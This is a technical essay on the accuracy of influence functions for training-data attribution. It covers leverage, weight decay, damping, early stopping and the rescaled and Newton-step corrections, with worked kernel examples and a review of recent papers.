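The influence function shrinks Δ to (1 − hᵢ)Δ and omits ½Δ². With a test label of +1 and λ = 1/3, it predicts a loss increase of 0.103, but the true increase is 0.395. Zhang and Zhang argue that ½Δ² is negligible because αᵢ is usually well below 1. That seems right for one image among thousands, except at test points that the model already predicts almost perfectly, where f(x) − y is close to zero and ½Δ² may be most of the effect.

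### A floor and a ceiling for the error

Zhang and Zhang turn the factor 1 − hᵢ into a lower bound on the error. The leverage hᵢ is a weighted average of the numbers μ/(μ + λ), where μ runs over the eigenvalues of K. The weights are the squares of the i-th entries of the eigenvectors, so they add up to 1. Since μ/(μ + λ) rises with μ, the average can't be smaller than its value at the smallest eigenvalue, λmin:

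hᵢ ≥ λmin / (λmin + λ)

For a test prediction, hᵢ is exactly the relative error of the influence function, so this bound applies directly. For the test loss, ½Δ² might cancel some of the error, and Theorem 3 allows for that:

|exact effect − estimate| ≥ λmin/(λmin + λ) · |exact effect| − ½Δ²

They also show that if no single training point dominates the αs and the model's average squared error on new data falls like 1/√n, then with high probability ½Δ² is at most of order 1/(λn^1.5). This bound grows as λ shrinks, so the theorem is less informative about losses when the penalty is very weak.

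In the two-point example with λ = 1/3, the eigenvalues are 1/3 and 2/3, so the lower bound on the leverage is 1/2, while the true leverage is 7/12. The bound can be much looser than this. Two identical images are enough to make λmin zero, and the bound then gives no information about any point, even one with high leverage.

Zhang and Zhang checked how loose the bound is on real images by computing the average relative error for values of λ from 1/16 to 16, on the same two-class MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks as before and on multi-class versions. They report that the bound reflected the actual error well. Since the bound is a theorem about the kernel model, this comparison tests only how tight the bound is, not whether the error of a finite network behaves the same way.

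They also mention an upper bound, λmax/(λmax + λ), but set it aside because the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to n, which pushes the bound towards 1. Their kernel allows a better one. A training point has the most leverage when it is the only point in the training set, because adding other points can only reduce how strongly its own label determines the prediction there. This kernel equals 1/2 for any input paired with itself, so a single point has a leverage of (1/2)/(1/2 + λ), and in general

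hᵢ ≤ 1 / (1 + 2λ)

For changes in a prediction, the gradient formula's estimate is therefore at least 11% of the true effect at λ = 1/16, and this minimum rises to 97% at λ = 16, whatever the data. At λ = 4 and λ = 10, the values used in the multi-class width experiment, the minimum is 89% and 95%, so the gradient formula would have been nearly as good as the exact one in that experiment. But at λ = 4, the residual on each training image is at least 89% as large as it would be if the network had not been trained on that image, so the network has hardly fitted any individual image.

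The same pattern appears with logistic regression, which is closer to how people train classifiers. Rubinstein and Hopkins (*Rescaled Influence Functions*, 2025) trained logistic regressions on features from pretrained networks, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data at a time, and refitted. On 1,800 dog and fish images with 2,048 features each, influence functions were accurate only under strong regularization. On film reviews with 512 features, they were accurate when the reviews far outnumbered the features and became less accurate as the training set shrank.

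Leverage explains this too. In these models the average leverage is at most the number of features divided by the number of examples, which is about 0.01 for the full set of 40,000 reviews. For the dog and fish images, this limit is above 1, so it is uninformative. Classical theory keeps the number of parameters fixed as the number of examples goes to infinity, so the average leverage goes to zero. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) explains that when both numbers grow together, leave-one-out effects no longer converge to the influence function, because the effect of each example depends on all the others.

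### Networks that fit their data exactly

As λ goes to zero, the network fits every label, so every residual and every influence score goes to zero, but the true effects do not. In the two-point example, the effect of removing the first point approaches −1.083.

It helps to follow what happens as a point loses its weight gradually. Suppose we lower the weight of point i from 1 to 1 − s, so that s = 1 removes it. Solving the weighted kernel regression gives

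share of the full effect on f(x) = (1 − hᵢ)s / (1 − hᵢs)

If hᵢ is close to 0, this is nearly a straight line in s, and extrapolating from a small change works. If hᵢ is close to 1, the curve stays almost flat and then rises steeply near the end. In the example with λ = 0.01, halving the weight of the first point produces only 2% of the effect of removing it. To get half the effect, we would have to cut the weight to about 2% of its original value.

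Without any penalty, the curve is flat at every positive weight, because a network that can fit every label exactly will do so for any positive weights, however small. The label stops constraining the network only when its weight is exactly zero. The influence function measures the slope at full weight, which is therefore zero.

Damping doesn't solve the problem. It changes the Hessian, but the formula gives zero because the training gradient is zero. Retraining from the already trained parameters wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the network still fits all the remaining examples and so its parameters don't change.

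In practice, training stops after finitely many steps, so the residuals are small but nonzero. Without a penalty, they depend on how far training had progressed on each example. Influence scores computed from them may then reflect when training stopped more than the effect of removing the example.

### Scores can be far too small and still rank well

If every training point has the same leverage, the influence function underestimates every effect on a prediction by the same factor. The estimates therefore rank the points correctly, and their Pearson and Spearman correlations with the true effects are both 1. In the two-point example, both points have a leverage of 7/12 when λ = 1/3, so the estimates are in the right order even though each is less than half the true effect.

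Rubinstein and Hopkins use this to explain why, in earlier experiments on removing groups of examples, influence functions consistently underestimated the effects but correlated well with them. They expect leverages to be similar for random data, and Cui's results support this. For squared error and Gaussian inputs, with about as many features as examples, Cui's formula for the distribution of leave-one-out effects uses the same correction constant for every point.

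In real data, leverage can vary more between points. Suppose point A has an estimated effect of 1 and a leverage of 0.2, while point B has an estimated effect of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.9. Their true effects are 1.25 and 5, so the influence function wrongly ranks A above B. Hu and colleagues prove that in linear regression, if only two points have noisy labels and their leverages differ, the influence function fails to find the most influential point for some ratio between the two errors. In their illustration, most points lie close to a line relating estimated effects to true effects, but the point with the highest leverage has the largest true effect and does not get the highest estimate. High-leverage points are often outliers, which many users are trying to find.

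Rubinstein and Hopkins found a failure of this kind in a classifier for cats and dogs. They chose groups of training images by several methods, some random and some based on similarity, and the relation between estimated and true effects differed for each method. When all the groups were considered together, the estimates didn't even rank them correctly by true effect.

A stronger penalty limits how badly the ranking can go wrong. For Zhang and Zhang's kernel, the two bounds on the leverage imply that 1 − hᵢ for one training point is at most 1 + 1/(2λ) times its value for another. At λ = 4 this ratio is at most 1.125, so the influence function can swap two points only if their true effects on the prediction are within 12.5% of each other. At λ = 0.01 the ratio could be as high as 51. Actual leverages may be much closer together than in this worst case, but weak regularization removes the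 guarantee for rankings as well as for the sizes of the effects.

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compares two networks for which the estimates had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with the true changes in loss. The estimates for a tiny network trained on the Iris data (150 flowers with four measurements each) matched the true changes apart from their overall scale, but many of those for a larger network trained on MNIST were far off.

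### What weight decay does in ordinary networks

The best-known evidence on regularization comes from Basu and colleagues, who used ordinary weight decay and compared influence scores with the results of retraining from the trained parameters. Their first network had five hidden units and was trained on the Iris data, so it was small enough to compute the exact Hessian. With weight decay, the Spearman correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.508. In a deeper network, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.72 when they increased the decay from 0.03 to 0.075.

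Results for larger networks were less consistent. For each one, Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss and retrained without each of the 40 training images with the highest scores. All the networks with weight decay used the same value, 0.001. The Spearman correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, decay | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
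| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Every network did better with weight decay on MNIST, but three of the five did better without it on CIFAR-10. Each correlation is based on only 40 images, so the differences for the two VGG networks could easily be due to chance, and the one for ResNet18 is borderline. Still, these results don't suggest that weight decay reliably helps large networks.

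In the small CNN, the correlation began to fall once the weight decay exceeded 0.01. The kernel formula predicts the opposite, since a larger λ always brings 1 − hᵢ closer to 1. But ordinary weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, so a strong penalty can take a network out of the kernel regime. A strong penalty also shrinks the true effects, as in the two-point example, which makes them harder to distinguish from retraining noise.

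The kernel theory agrees with the clearest of these results, the large gains in the smallest networks, but does not explain the whole pattern. It also mainly concerns magnitudes, and rankings only secondarily, while Basu and colleagues mostly measured rankings.

### Does a fixed weight decay get weaker as networks widen?

In Basu and colleagues' width experiment, also on the Iris data, increasing the width from 8 to 50 units lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. In Zhang and Zhang's network, however, the factor 1 − hᵢ approaches a fixed value as width grows, so extra width should not make the gradient formula steadily worse.

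One possible explanation is that the same weight decay is a weaker penalty in a wider network. This is an inference from the kernel formulas, and Basu and colleagues don't propose it. Zhang and Zhang divide the network's output by √m, which keeps the kernel finite. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) describes the same method for deep networks, with a scaling factor in every layer. Ordinary code has no such factor and instead starts the weights at smaller values in wider layers. The gradient with respect to an output weight is then the activation of its hidden unit, which doesn't shrink as the layer widens. The kernel adds up m products of these activations, so it grows in proportion to m. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (2020) also notes that the kernel diverges under this standard parameterization.

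Multiplying the kernel by m with λ fixed has the same effect on the leverages as dividing λ by m. Going from 8 to 50 units would thus cut the effective penalty by a factor of about six. In the two-point example, the same cut from λ = 1/3 would lower the estimate from 42% to 11% of the actual effect.

The algebra is correct, but there are several reasons to doubt that it explains the result. It implies smaller scores, but the ranking gets worse only if the leverages also spread apart. Fifty units is far from infinite width. The kernel also may not stay fixed. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) reports that under the standard parameterization it keeps changing during training, even in the infinite-width limit and after dividing out its growth with width. Basu and colleagues' account of the width experiment doesn't mention weight decay, and if they used none, there was no penalty to weaken.

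The best available test is by Epifano and colleagues, who ran the Iris experiments 50 times for each setting, with and without weight decay. Models with regularization again had higher correlations, but neither width nor depth had a significant effect in any type of model. Fifty runs should have been enough to detect a fall from 0.82 to 0.56, unless the correlations varied enormously from run to run.

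Their experiment differed from the original in that they retrained only the top layer and used only its gradients in the scores. This makes it an easier test of influence functions in general, but it is still a fair test of the weight-decay explanation, since the top layer's gradients are the ones that make the kernel grow with width. The correlations did not fall with width in the networks with weight decay, though they should have if a fixed decay of 0.005 had become too weak in the wider networks and this had disturbed the ranking.

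Width may therefore have no effect on ranking, at least in networks this small. The prediction about the size of the estimates is still open, because a Spearman correlation measures only ranking. To test it, one could fit a line relating the estimated effects to the measured ones at each of several widths, once with a fixed weight decay and once with a decay that grows in proportion to width. If the argument is right, the estimates will shrink relative to the measured effects only when the decay is fixed.

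## Judging which training points and which stages of training have reliable scores

The influence function estimates the effect of training point i on a prediction as 1 − hᵢ times the true effect, where hᵢ is the point's leverage. The estimate is therefore less accurate for points with higher leverage, which depends on the training inputs and λ but not on the labels. A point has high leverage when few other training inputs resemble it, so isolated examples get the least accurate scores.

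### A third point

The two-point example had an input at 0° with label +1 and another at 60° with label −1. Add a third input at 70°, also with label −1, and set λ = 0.01. The shares of the true effect that the influence function keeps are:

| Training input | Nearest other input | Share kept, two points | Share kept, three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 60° away | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 60° | 10° away | 2.2% | 13.2% |
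| 70° | 10° away | – | 12.3% |

The new point at 70° makes the score of its neighbour at 60° six times more accurate but barely changes the accuracy of the score for the isolated point at 0°. A model trained without the point at 60° still predicts −0.74 there, because the point at 70° has the same label. Without the point at 0°, the model predicts −0.28 there, although the label is +1. The influence function uses the small error that remains after training on a point to approximate the error the model would make without it, and this approximation is much worse for the point at 0°.

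This can put the points in the wrong order. At a test input of 40°, the model predicts −0.35. Removing the isolated point lowers the prediction by 0.448, and removing the point at 60° raises it by 0.196. The influence function estimates these changes as −0.010 and +0.026, so it ranks the point at 60° as more than twice as influential as the isolated one, when the reverse is true.

This matters for an auditor looking for outliers, but less for one looking for a mislabelled image among similar images, because that image has ordinary inputs and low leverage.

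### Theorem 4 and its condition

Zhang and Zhang prove a result of this kind for clustered data. Each training input comes from one of several clusters, cluster k holds a fraction pₖ of the n points, and every point lies within a distance r of its cluster's centre. Their Theorem 4 says that for a point i in cluster k,

|exact effect − estimate| ≤ √(γ/(n²pₖ)) · |exact effect| + ½Δ²

where the effects are on the test loss and Δ is again the exact change in the test prediction. The square root is an upper bound on the leverage, and it shrinks as the cluster gets bigger.

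In the proof, the leverage hᵢ is the weight that ridge regression puts on point i when reconstructing the gradient at xᵢ from all the training gradients. A cruder reconstruction averages the gradients of the nₖ points in the cluster, with a weight of 1/nₖ on each. Ridge regression finds the shortest weight vector that achieves its own level of accuracy, so if the plain average is at least as accurate, the ridge weight vector has length at most 1/√nₖ. The constant γ limits how much of that length can fall on point i. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the weights spread evenly within a cluster, γ has to be about 1/pₖ, and the bound on the leverage becomes 1/nₖ.

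The plain average is accurate enough only if λ is large. The theorem requires

λ > √2 ε λmax / (1 − √2 ε), with ε² = 2r² + arccos(1 − 2r²)

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K. When r = 0.1, which allows two points in a cluster to be about 11° apart, λ must be almost twice λmax. And λmax grows in proportion to n. If typical images were 60° apart, the average kernel value would be 1/6, and λmax would be at least 833 for 5,000 images. The condition would then demand a λ above 1,600, while the largest value in Zhang and Zhang's regularization test was 16.

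Even for clusters as tight as r = 0.001, λ would have to exceed 56 in this case. But the leverage is never more than 1/(1 + 2λ), so at λ = 56 every estimated change in a prediction is within 1% of the truth, however isolated the point. The theorem therefore explains differences in accuracy only where the errors are already very small.

Zhang and Zhang reply that a small r keeps the condition manageable, and that their experiments show the same pattern whether λ is large or small. They are probably right about the pattern. Exact copies follow it without any condition, because nₖ identical inputs lower the ceiling on the leverage from 1/(1 + 2λ) to 1/(nₖ + 2λ) for any λ. Near copies are harder, because in the three-point example the theorem would need λ to be about 1.7, even though the neighbours clearly have better scores at λ = 0.01. As λ goes to zero, all three shares also go to zero, but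 the share for the point at 60° stays about seven times that of the isolated point.

### Density in real images

Zhang and Zhang tested the prediction on images. They used a Gaussian kernel density estimate to estimate how densely the training data surrounds each image, and compared this with the relative error of the influence function. Images in denser regions had smaller errors on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, including in the multi-class versions. They also compared the bound with the actual error on simulated clusters in 100 dimensions, with r = 0.001 and each cluster twice the size of the one before.

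Like the regularization test, these tests involve no trained networks. The density estimate is also not fully independent of the leverage, because it sums the similarities between an image and all the others, and the leverage depends on similarities between the same images. The experiment is good evidence that isolation matters at ordinary values of λ, but it doesn't show that density is a separate property that drives the error.

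*Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions* (Pauwels, Bach and Vert, 2018) proves that leverage falls as density rises when the penalty λ is close to zero and the data is plentiful. The theorem covers a class of kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, such as the Laplace kernel, but not the NTK. For the Laplace kernel in d dimensions, leverage is proportional to the density raised to the power −1/(d + 1). Reducing the density by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies the leverage by 10 in two dimensions, but by only 1.9 in ten dimensions.

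Probability density may matter little in high dimensions. Images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, which would make density matter more, but a density estimate still should not be expected to predict a score's error. Computing the leverage itself is safer.

### Influential examples make the fitted function more complicated

Zhang and Zhang also found that the planes with little influence mostly had daylight or an airport behind them, while the influential ones had more varied backgrounds, such as grassland, dusk and midnight. To quantify this, they used the norm of the function fitted without a penalty, √(yᵀK⁻¹y). In the kernel regime, this norm is the distance the parameters must move from their starting point to fit every label. They defined the complexity of a group of examples as the amount by which the norm falls when the group is removed.

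When the training images were sorted by influence into ten groups, from most harmful to most helpful, the groups at the two ends added the most to the norm. Both make the function more complicated, but the complexity added by the most helpful images improves its predictions on new data, while the complexity added by the most harmful images worsens them.

Part of this follows from the algebra. Removing one point lowers the squared norm by qᵢᵢ times the square of the point's leave-one-out error, where qᵢᵢ is now the diagonal entry of K⁻¹. The exact effect on any test prediction is also proportional to that error. A point that the others predict perfectly therefore has no influence and adds no complexity.

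The other factor, qᵢᵢ, measures how poorly the other training gradients can reproduce the gradient at that point, so it is large for isolated points. The squared norm also depends heavily on the labels. If one point has a squared norm of 2, adding a second point 10° away raises the squared norm by 0.07 when the labels agree and by 55 when they disagree. A high complexity can therefore mean an unusual image or an ordinary image with the wrong label, and only the unusual image is likely to have an especially inaccurate score compared with its neighbours.

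### Stopping early acts like a penalty

Everything so far describes a model at the end of training. For squared error without a penalty, the kernel model also has a closed form at every earlier time t:

f(x; t) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−tK))y

Zhang and Zhang average the squared errors here, so they write 2t/n in place of t, which only changes the units of time. The exact kernel effect of point i at time t is the difference between the expression's values with and without that point.

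Each eigenvector of K defines one component of the labels. By time t, the model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−tμ) of the component with eigenvalue μ. Ridge regression trained to the end learns a fraction μ/(μ + λ). Both learn a larger fraction of the components with larger eigenvalues, so stopping early acts as regularization. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) matched the two by setting t = 1/λ and proved that the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

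The match is looser for attribution. For a single isolated training point, we can take the slope of the prediction with respect to the point's weight, extrapolate it to a weight of zero, and compare the result with the true effect of removing the point. When training stops early, computing this slope means differentiating through the whole training run.

| Fraction of the label learned | Share kept, ridge | Share kept, early stopping |
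|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 10% | 26% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% |

The estimates are most accurate early in training. At the very start, f(x; t) is about t · k(x)ᵀy, a sum over the training points in which each point's contribution is proportional to its weight, so the linear extrapolation is accurate. The extrapolation fails for a point once the model has mostly fitted it, which happens at different times for different points.

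With early stopping, dividing a point's training error by 1 − hᵢ no longer gives its exact leave-one-out error either. Removing a point also changes the eigenvectors that determine what the model learns first, and the formula doesn't account for this change. In the two-point example, late in training without a penalty, the formula gives a leave-one-out error of 2 for the first point, but the true value is 4/3.

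A leverage formula for ridge regression may not apply when training stops early, even if it averages the leverages. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that a version using the average leverage gives the wrong test error at almost every stopping time, even for a correctly specified linear model with Gaussian inputs. With 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, its estimates were very inaccurate, while true leave-one-out error stayed accurate throughout.

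### Clean labels first, wrong labels later

Zhang and Zhang used the closed form to track influence during training after flipping the labels of 40% of the training images. At each time, they measured the proportions of clean and mislabelled images among the most influential training images for 1,000 test images. Clean images dominated at first, then mislabelled ones did, and after that the influence of the mislabelled images gradually declined.

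The eigenvalues may explain the first two stages. Correct labels tend to agree among similar images, so they lie mostly along the large-eigenvalue directions, which the model learns first. Randomly flipped labels spread over all directions, and the model takes much longer to fit them. This is consistent with the usual advice to stop training early when labels are noisy.

The decline is harder to explain. Zhang and Zhang attribute it to the model having learned the noise by then. But learning an example does not by itself reduce the effect of removing it. In the two-point example, the exact effect of removing the first point keeps growing until the model fits both labels perfectly. Another possibility is that the clean images catch up in influence late in training, when the model fits the fine details that distinguish them. The proportions alone are not enough to tell which explanation is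 right.

### Influence can change sign

An example can also be harmful at one stage of training and helpful at another, even when the kernel never changes. This happens with the two points at 0° and 60°, without a penalty, when the test input is at −20° and has label +1. Early in training, the second point pulls the test prediction slightly towards its own label of −1, so removing it helps. By the end, removing it hurts because it lowers the test prediction by 0.27. This is because, as before, the first point has a larger coefficient when the second is present (here 3 instead of 2), and the test input is much closer to the first point. The second point switches from harmful to helpful when the model has learned a little over 40% of each label.

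*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports that influence changes sign during training in a two-layer linear network that learns features. The training data describes animals and plants, and the network learns the broad categories before the narrow ones. Training on "dog" helps with "sparrow" while the network is learning to tell animals from plants, but hurts later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without single examples gave a similar pattern over time. In another test, removing an example for only a short period did the most damage when its estimated influence peaked.

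For language models, the paper uses the method from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, which samples parameters near a checkpoint and measures how the losses on two examples vary together. This suits the middle of training because it doesn't require the checkpoint to be at a minimum. In the Pythia models, the influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to grow after about 128 steps, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. Earlier work had found that the circuit for continuing such patterns follows a similar course. Giving these tokens more weight when the circuit began to form sped up its formation more than giving them more weight earlier. This experiment provides causal evidence about timing but doesn't check the score of any single example.

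Individual examples seem to vary a lot in when they matter during training. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (2025) left out each of 256 MNIST images for one epoch at a time and measured the change in loss. Some images mattered mostly early, some mostly late, and some about equally throughout, while the influence of others fluctuated strongly.

### When the model sees an example

Large language models often see each example only once, so its effect also depends on when they see it. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) estimate the effect of removing an example from a single training step. They start with the change its gradient made at that step and follow it through all the later steps. Each later step multiplies the change by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian for that step's batch. Later examples with similar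 gradients shrink the change, much as a near-duplicate lowers a point's leverage.

On a small MNIST network, these estimates correlated strongly with the results of retraining, while ordinary influence functions correlated only weakly. The ordinary formula uses only the final model, so it gives two identical examples the same score even if the model trained on one at the start and the other at the end.

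For Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, the estimated influence was briefly very high at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose towards the end. The method treats the optimizer as plain gradient descent, and Wang and colleagues did not check these scores by retraining the language model with individual examples removed. They did find that choosing training batches carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout, and cut the computation needed for selection by more than a factor of five.

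## Correcting the scores for leverage and choosing the damping

In the kernel regime, the influence function underestimates the change in a prediction by a factor of 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the leverage of the removed point, so dividing by that factor gives the exact change. Rubinstein and Hopkins apply the same correction to a wider class of models and call the result the rescaled influence function. The correction needs the right Hessian, but most people who compute influence scores damp the Hessian with a constant unrelated to how they trained the model.

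### The Newton step

Removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature of the loss, which the influence function ignores. A Newton step takes it into account. Starting from the trained parameters θ̂, we replace the loss on the remaining examples with its quadratic approximation and jump to the minimum:

θ̂ + H′⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

The sum runs over the removed examples, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H′ is the Hessian of the summed loss without those examples. Replacing H′ with the full Hessian H gives the influence function. If the loss is quadratic in the parameters, as in kernel regression, the Newton step gives the retrained solution exactly. For other losses the step is approximate, because the curvature changes as the parameters move.

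The drawback is that every new group of examples needs a new matrix inverse. For a single example there is a shortcut. In a linear model with one output, example i adds cᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ to the Hessian, where φᵢ is its feature vector and cᵢ is the curvature of its loss with respect to the output. For squared error cᵢ = 1, and for logistic regression cᵢ = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A standard identity for such rank-one changes gives

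(H − cᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹φᵢ = H⁻¹φᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), with hᵢ = cᵢφᵢᵀH⁻¹φᵢ

The loss gradient gᵢ is a multiple of φᵢ, so the Newton step for one example is the ordinary influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ. With squared error, hᵢ is the leverage from before. A user who already has H⁻¹φᵢ needs only one more inner product. (Park and colleagues derive TRAK from the same single-example step.)

In the two-point example with λ = 1/3, the influence function estimates that removing the first point changes the test prediction by −0.226. The point's leverage is 7/12, so the correction divides this estimate by 1 − 7/12 = 5/12, which gives the exact change of −0.541. In the three-point example, where the influence function ranked two points in the wrong order, the correction gives their true effects of −0.448 and +0.196 and so ranks them correctly.

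The estimated change in test loss also depends on how we use the corrected prediction. In the two-point example, multiplying the change in the prediction by the slope of the loss gives an increase of 0.248, while evaluating the loss at the new prediction gives the true increase of 0.395. Rubinstein and Hopkins evaluate the loss at the new parameters, but found that the choice made little difference in their experiments.

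### Adding up corrected scores for a group

Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' corrected scores. Sorting these scores is still enough to find the group of a given size with the largest estimated effect, which is the main convenience of influence functions.

When we remove several points together, the sum of their corrected scores is no longer exact, even for squared error. If we remove both points in the two-point example, the prediction falls by 0.541, to zero. The corrected scores add up to −0.650, which is 20% too large, and the ordinary scores add up to −0.271, which is half the true effect.

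Near-duplicates cause much larger errors. In the three-point example, the points at 60° and 70° have the same label, so each can stand in for the other. Removing only the first raises the prediction at 40° by 0.196, removing only the second raises it by 0.002, and removing both raises it by 0.935. The corrected scores sum to about 0.2, which misses nearly 80% of the effect of removing both, although each score is exactly right for its own point. A Newton step for the pair would give the right answer because it removes the curvature of both points at once.

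### Tests on frozen features

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the corrected scores in the same logistic regression experiments that showed where ordinary influence functions fail. The five main tasks used images, sound clips and emails, with word counts as the email features. The smallest training set had 1,600 sound clips with 512 features each. For each task, they removed groups of training examples in 40 different sizes, up to 5% of the training data, including some groups chosen for their high influence scores. They then measured the changes in test predictions, test loss and loss on the original training set.

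In nearly every case, the corrected scores were close to the true changes and to the full Newton step, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the changes. The corrected scores were still accurate on the cat and dog images, where the ordinary scores had failed to rank the groups correctly, but they were less accurate on the sound clips. Rubinstein and Hopkins present these comparisons as scatter plots, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

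The correction made the most difference where the ordinary scores had become inaccurate, which happened when there were few film reviews or when the penalty on the dog and fish images was weak. The corrected scores mostly stayed accurate in these cases, with some errors on the smallest sets of reviews. The algebra no longer guarantees this accuracy for logistic regression, so these experiments are a real test of the correction.

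Another experiment imitated a simple attack on the training data of a model that distinguishes trucks from automobiles. The attacker tries to make the model misclassify a particular test image by adding that image to the training set with the wrong label. In one case, the attacker labeled an automobile as a truck. Rubinstein and Hopkins estimated how much removing the image would change the model's output on the same image. The corrected scores were much closer to the true effects than the ordinary scores, which tended to be too small.

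The correction is well suited to an attack like this, because the training gradient and the ordinary score shrink as the model fits the wrong label. But the experiment measured the accuracy of the estimates, not how many bad images a user would find by sorting them. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the method to be a secure general defence.

### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 3.1 in their paper bounds the gap between the sum of corrected scores and the Newton step for the whole group. It makes four assumptions:

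- The loss on each training example is convex in the parameters.
- No example has too large a gradient or supplies nearly all the curvature in some direction. For squared error, the second condition keeps every leverage some distance below 1.
- Different examples are nearly orthogonal once we adjust for curvature.
- The test quantity, such as a prediction or a loss, does not depend too strongly on the direction of any one training example.

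The bound grows with the square of the group size k. It applies only up to a maximum k, which falls as examples overlap more or as the highest leverage gets closer to 1. In the three-point example this maximum is about 0.1, so the theorem doesn't cover removing even one point.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also estimate what the bound means for linear regression with Gaussian features. With n examples and d features, the sum is close to the Newton step when k is much smaller than n/√d. The cat and dog task has 9,600 images and 2,048 features, so n/√d is about 212, or 2% of the images. The results therefore stay good for somewhat larger removals, up to 5%, than this calculation suggests, although the calculation leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

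The theorem does not cover the gap between the Newton step and actual retraining. A follow-up paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), analyzes that gap for convex losses. For logistic regression with Gaussian features and n much larger than both k² and d², it proves upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. Dividing these bounds by the size of the effect gives a relative error, for removing one example, of about d/n for the influence function and √d/n for the Newton step. Since d/n is also roughly the average leverage, the kernel formula and the logistic regression result give similar error sizes for the influence function.

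The follow-up proposes a second correction for groups. Removing a random 5% of the data removes about 5% of the curvature in every direction, so the remaining examples constrain the parameters less. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the sum by n/(n − k). On synthetic data and on the film reviews, this made the estimates for random groups about as accurate as the Newton step. The correction can't improve a linear datamodeling score (LDS), however, because the random subsets in that test are all the same size and so get the same factor.

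### Networks trained end to end

The single-point correction is exact for a very wide network that stays in the kernel regime and is trained with squared error and a matching penalty. Neither paper tests the correction on an ordinary network trained end to end. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect, but do not show, that high-dimensional logistic regression is a good model for high-dimensional machine learning in general.

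The convexity assumption clearly fails. The follow-up has a theorem that applies without it, provided the loss on the remaining data curves upwards near the end of the Newton step and its curvature changes slowly along the step. It then guarantees a local minimum nearby, but retraining may end up in a different one. The removed example may also have helped shape the features, and a correction based on the final gradients cannot include that effect.

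The corrected score can also be numerically unreliable when a network fits its data almost perfectly, because it divides a tiny training gradient by a value of 1 − hᵢ that may also be tiny. If the true value of 1 − hᵢ is 0.02 and an approximate Hessian gives 0.04, the score is half what it should be. With early stopping, the correction is wrong even if we compute the leverage exactly.

### Damping is not the training penalty

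The damping constant γ added to the Hessian can be very different from the penalty used in training. In one experiment, *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses a weight decay of 0.03 to train a small network and a damping constant of 0.5 to compute influence scores.

The two-point example shows what extra damping does. The model here always has λ = 1/3, and only the Hessian in the score changes:

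| Damping added | Score, first point | Score, second point | First point after leverage correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.226 | −0.045 | −0.541 |
| 1 | −0.099 | −0.009 | −0.135 |
| 10 | −0.017 | −0.0003 | −0.017 |

The leverage correction recovers the true effect only when the damping is zero. With a damping of 1, the corrected score is a quarter of what it should be, because the leverage is then that of a model with a much stronger penalty than the real one. The correction therefore requires computing both the score and the leverage with the penalty used in training.

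Damping also changes the relative sizes of the scores. The second point's true effect is 20% of the first point's, and the undamped scores have the same ratio. The ratio of the scores falls to 9% with a damping of 1 and to 1.5% with a damping of 10. The second point has a kernel value of zero with the test input, so it affects the prediction only by changing the first point's coefficient. Heavy damping removes such indirect effects, so the scores reflect only direct similarity between gradients.

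When a network is trained without a penalty and the damping is too small, directions with almost no curvature dominate the score, so a small error in those directions can outweigh the contributions of all the others.

### Choosing the damping without retraining

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, measured how much this choice matters by computing LDS for several attribution methods on digits, two classes of CIFAR-10 and text, using 50 retrained models per experiment. In one case, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions. The best settings varied between datasets and models, so a value that works in one paper may work poorly elsewhere.

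TRAK compresses gradients into fewer dimensions to save computation. Keeping more dimensions had sometimes lowered the LDS, even though it should preserve more information. Wang, Deng and colleagues also found the cause: the damping was too low for the larger matrix, which is closer to singular. Once they tuned the damping, more dimensions gave better scores.

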